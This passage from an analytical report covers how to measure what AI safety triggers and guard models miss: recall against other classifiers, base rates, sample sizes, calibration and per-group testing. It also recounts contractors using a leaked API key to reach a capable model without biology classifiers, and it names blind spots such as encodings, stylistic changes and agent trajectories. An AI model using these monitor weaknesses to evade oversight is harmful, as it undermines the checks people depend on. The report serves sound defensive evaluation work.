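The staff found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the review had weaknesses. It checked prompts, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. Sonnet 5 would also have missed some harmful messages, and the published account doesn't report its recall. The review is weakest for the red-teaming group, because a malicious contractor's transcripts would have looked like everyone else's. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 in the table, and 35 of those 378 were real misuse, a sample of that size would still miss all 35 about 5% of the time.

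Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind probably exist without its knowledge. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so, as thezvi (2026) also notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

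An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's API, and used models that were not part of their work. For about two weeks, they used Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

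*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls that Anthropic is building to prevent similar mistakes by its own employees. The controls would stop staff from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intends. Anthropic has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

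## Measuring what a trigger misses

Operators have plenty of evidence about a trigger's false alarms but little about its misses. Users complain when a system blocks a harmless question, and staff who review flagged conversations can see which flags were wrong. But nobody normally reads the conversations in which the trigger didn't fire, and someone who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report getting one.

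To count misses, an evaluator has to find harmful outputs without relying on the trigger. Each of the usual ways of doing this can make a trigger look better than it is.

### Recall measured against another classifier

The cheapest method is to compare the trigger with a stronger classifier. Anthropic's 78% for Claude's self-assessment is a figure of this kind, so it leaves out every harmful conversation that both overlooked. If the stronger classifier's flags are all correct, the true recall is

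0.78 × r + s × (1 − r),

where r is the share of harmful conversations that the stronger classifier catches, and s is the share of the rest that self-assessment catches. If r is 80%, the true recall lies somewhere between 62% and 82%. It is probably in the lower part of that range, because conversations that fool one classifier tend to be hard for others too. With s at 20%, it would be 66%.

Human review of randomly chosen conversations avoids this problem. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of check on Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker, Slingshot AI, employs four of the six researchers. A classifier watches Ash's users for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and displays crisis resources when it finds them. The researchers ran a language-model judge on 20,000 real conversations, and psychologists read those that only the judge had flagged,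 confirming 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway, so the classifier's misses rarely became failures of the whole system.

The classifier had also flagged 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. If all 456 were real cases, its recall measured this way would be 456 out of 536, or 85%. Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without seeing either verdict, and found six cases. At that rate, the 20,000 conversations would contain about 200 cases. If the classifier missed at least 80 of them, its recall was at most 60%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could be anywhere from about 70 to 440, but even with 440 cases, recall could not exceed 82%.

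### Guard models as judges

Studies of interventions often have thousands of answers to score, so they use a guard model as the judge. Kim and colleagues, for example, scored SafeRemind with Llama Guard 3. Using a guard model this way favours any method whose trigger makes the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful answers, and the judge flags 80 of them. Trigger A uses the same guard model as the judge, and trigger B uses a different signal.

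| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, out of the 80 that the judge recognises | 80 | 70 |
| Stopped, out of the 20 that the judge overlooks | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful answers left, according to the judge | 0 | 10 |
| Harmful answers actually left | 20 | 15 |

The judge gives A a perfect score, although B stops more harmful answers.

Real guard models can miss more than 20% of harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran four of them on the same items from six public benchmarks. About half the items were harmful, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of those and ShieldGemma 50.2%. Some of these items fall outside the guards' own policies (ShieldGemma's covers only four types of harm), but a researcher who uses such a guard as a general judge still won't see those harms in the results.

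Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on answers to jailbreak attacks. On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, three judges were right 51% to 59% of the time. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, those three were right 17% to 30% of the time.

These accuracies probably understate how well judges do in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The 6,642 labels therefore include no harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't measure how often it misses them.

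Style can also affect a judge's verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the answers in one dataset raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Many interventions change an answer's style, for example by adding an apology or a warning, so part of a measured improvement could come from judge errors caused by the new style.

Some checks of judges are more reassuring, but they don't always show how often a judge agrees with people on the same answer, which we need to know to validate it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. With those totals, the two could have disagreed on as few as 14 answers or as many as 286. The people rating the answers also have to apply the definition the study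 needs, because evaluators define a successful jailbreak differently, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out.

### When harm is rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, but harm in real traffic may be very rare. The table shows how a trigger with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would perform on a million conversations.

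| Harmful share of conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Unflagged conversations per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 390,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% | 447 |
| 0.01% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 45,000 |

In the last row, 100 of the million conversations are harmful. Almost all flagged conversations are false alarms, and a reviewer would have to read about 45,000 unflagged ones to find one miss.

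*SITO* (2026) tests a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). The paper calculates precision, the share of flags that are correct, as if harm made up 1%, 5% or 10% of messages. It also gives a cautious estimate, using the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false-positive rate. The two estimates can differ greatly. If a service flags none of 100 harmless messages, its measured precision is 100%, but its true false-positive rate could still be 3.7%. At that rate, with 90% recall and harm in 1% of messages, only about 20% of flags would be correct.

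Rare harm also distorts any score that adds the two kinds of error together. Hu calculates a cost for each moderator:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The table uses Hu's error rates for two general-purpose models, with π at 5%, and adds a trigger that never fires.

| Moderator | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Cost, λ = 1 | Cost, λ = 10 |
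|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9% | 19% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| No trigger | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If missed harm and false alarms are weighted equally, the model that misses more than half of the harm scores better than the one that misses 9%, and never intervening scores better than either. Overall accuracy also weights the two errors equally, so it is a poor measure of a safety trigger when harm is rare.

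### Small samples

A trigger that misses nothing in a small test may still miss some harmful outputs. If it misses 1% of them, it has about a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row. A test of 299 cases with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases with no misses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this calculation for the rate at which a model produces harmful answers, and the same mathematics applies to misses.

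These numbers assume that the cases are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a trigger recognises one paraphrase, it will probably recognise the others. Kaur's correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 cases provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur describes this as an approximation. Similarly, an attacker who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last response, has run one trial and not a hundred.

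Only harmful cases make a recall estimate more precise. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 of them are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. But if harm occurs in 0.01% of conversations, an evaluator would have to label a million random conversations to find 100 harmful ones.

The Ash study's random sample contained only six cases. The language-model judge caught all of them, but with so few, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues also report that users at risk went without crisis resources in at most 0.5% of conversations, but that is a share of all conversations, nearly all of which involved no risk. Among at-risk users, six successes out of six would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

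### How often a trigger fires

Studies seldom report how often a trigger fires. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) do so in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* for reasoning models they trained to write a safety analysis between their thinking and their answer when a request seems risky. Tags enclose the analysis, so anyone can see whether the trigger fired. It fired on nearly all harmful requests and jailbreaks, and on almost no general questions. It fired occasionally on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the model then usually answered.

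These rates help separate misses from weak interventions. After both stages of training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave unsafe answers to 13.3% of the requests in HEx-PHI, down from 44.0%. The analysis appeared almost every time, so most of those unsafe answers probably came after it. Miao and colleagues noticed the same problem after the first stage and added the second to make the analysis more effective.

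A trigger's recall is the share of harmful answers it catches. This differs from the rate at which it fires on harmful requests, because the model would have refused many of those requests anyway. Before the training, this model gave unsafe answers to 35.2% of AdvBench. Suppose the trigger stays silent on 2% of the requests. It misses no harmful answers if the model would have refused all of those requests, and 2 of every 35.2 (5.7%) if the model would have answered all of them harmfully.

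The test requests also came from the same broad categories as the training data, which consisted of general, harmful and jailbreak requests. The results therefore don't show whether the trigger would fire on an ordinary programming request that leads to insecure code.

### Uneven coverage

A guard's recall can vary greatly between subjects. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on rules from many fields, using equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. For its Instagram rules, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across social media, average precision was 70% and average recall was 48%, so the guards missed more than half of the unsafe examples.

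Guards built for chat do even worse on the records of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on records from two such agents. It caught 40% of the unsafe records from OpenClaw and 10% of those from Codex, a coding agent. Its accuracy on the Codex records was still 55%, because half of them were safe and it raised no false alarms. *StepGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern on a related benchmark, where Qwen3Guard had an accuracy of 53.2% and an F1 score of 7.3%. If about half of those records were unsafe, Qwen3Guard caught roughly 4% of them.

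Implied harm is also hard to detect. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards on instructions for a robot at three levels of difficulty. With a threshold that produced one false alarm on 71 harmless instructions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of the easiest harmful instructions, 84% of the middle group and 27% of the hardest. Allowing seven false alarms reduced the misses, but the robot still carried out 13% to 62% of the hardest tasks unflagged, depending on the guard. The first threshold is also imprecise, because one false alarm in 71 could reflect a true rate as high as 7.6%.

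*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found that many of their flags for manipulation and aggression were wrong. The judges' overall false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, so comparing their recall without adjusting for those rates would mean little.

Labels are less certain for less common languages. In the multilingual study described above, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers from Llama-3-8B. They rated 305 and 307 answers safe in English, respectively, and 88 and 111 in Swahili. The Swahili counts differed partly because the judges disagreed about which answers were too garbled to grade. A guard's measured recall in Swahili would therefore depend on which judge supplied the labels. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards, found that disguising a prompt with a cipher or another encoding also makes harm harder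 to detect.

Sending a guard's least confident verdicts to a human reviewer helps catch its mistakes only if the guard is less confident when it is wrong. Hu tested this on general-purpose models acting as moderators. When people reviewed the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the other half was 8% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17% overall, and 25% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 32% overall. OLMo-2-7B was therefore confident in many of its wrong verdicts.

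Specialised guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, but an accurate guard can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was one of the most accurate guards it tested, yet made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than the best-calibrated guard. A standard correction called temperature scaling brings a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. In Hu's tests, it cut the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But it doesn't change any verdict or the order in which verdicts would reach a reviewer, so the model still misses the same items.

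### Testing a trigger group by group

An evaluator could measure misses more directly with the following test:

1. Turn the intervention off and have the model answer a wide range of requests, including ordinary ones that might lead to harmful answers. Do the same with several fine-tuned versions of the model.
2. Have people label the answers without seeing the trigger's verdicts. If there are too many, a judge can select likely harmful ones, but people should also label a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.
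3. Sort the harmful answers by the generator's confidence, by subject, and by how the developers fine-tuned the model.
4. Run the trigger on all the answers, and set its threshold so that it fires on a fixed share of the harmless ones, such as 5%. The recalibration method of Einbinder and colleagues does this.
5. Report the miss rate in each group, with the number of answers it is based on.

Without the fixed rate in step 4, a trigger could look better just because it fires more often. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors at a matched false-alarm rate. Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5% of harmful cases, while a monitor that reads activations caught between about 22% and 44%, depending mainly on which token it read.

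Some triggers lose most of their recall under a strict limit on false positives. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for images and text that reasons before it gives a verdict. Its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so moving the threshold had little effect. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

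The example below, with invented numbers, shows why the groups matter. The trigger is an uncertainty gate, and the evaluator has 1,000 harmful answers from a general model and a version of it fine-tuned for coding.

| Group | Harmful answers | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, unsure | 620 | 12 | 2% |
| General model, confident | 240 | 19 | 8% |
| Coding model, unsure | 80 | 4 | 5% |
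| Coding model, confident | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 92 | 9% |

The overall recall of 91% is high, but the gate misses nearly all of the coding model's confident harmful answers. Sorting by only one property understates the problem, because the miss rate is 25% for confident harmful answers across all models and 44% for all harmful answers from the coding model. A company that uses only the coding model would get a recall of 56%, or less if a larger share of the model's harmful answers were confident.

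Sixty answers are enough to expose a failure this large, because the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 86% to 99%. Showing that a group is safe takes many more, since a group of 60 with no misses could still have a miss rate of nearly 5%. Five subjects, two levels of confidence and three versions of the model make 30 groups, which would require 1,800 harmful answers at 60 each. One or two of these groups may look bad by chance, so the evaluator should retest any suspicious group on new answers.

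Evaluations also need to report the false-alarm rate by group. A trigger that fires on 5% of harmless answers overall might fire on 1% of answers to cooking questions and 20% of answers to medical ones, and doctors would then face most of the false alarms.

Miss rates for each group also let operators adjust for their own users. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The mix of harmful answers in a test is therefore unlikely to match the mix in a particular product. An operator can weight each group's miss rate by how often that group occurs in the product's traffic, which isn't possible with a single overall recall figure.
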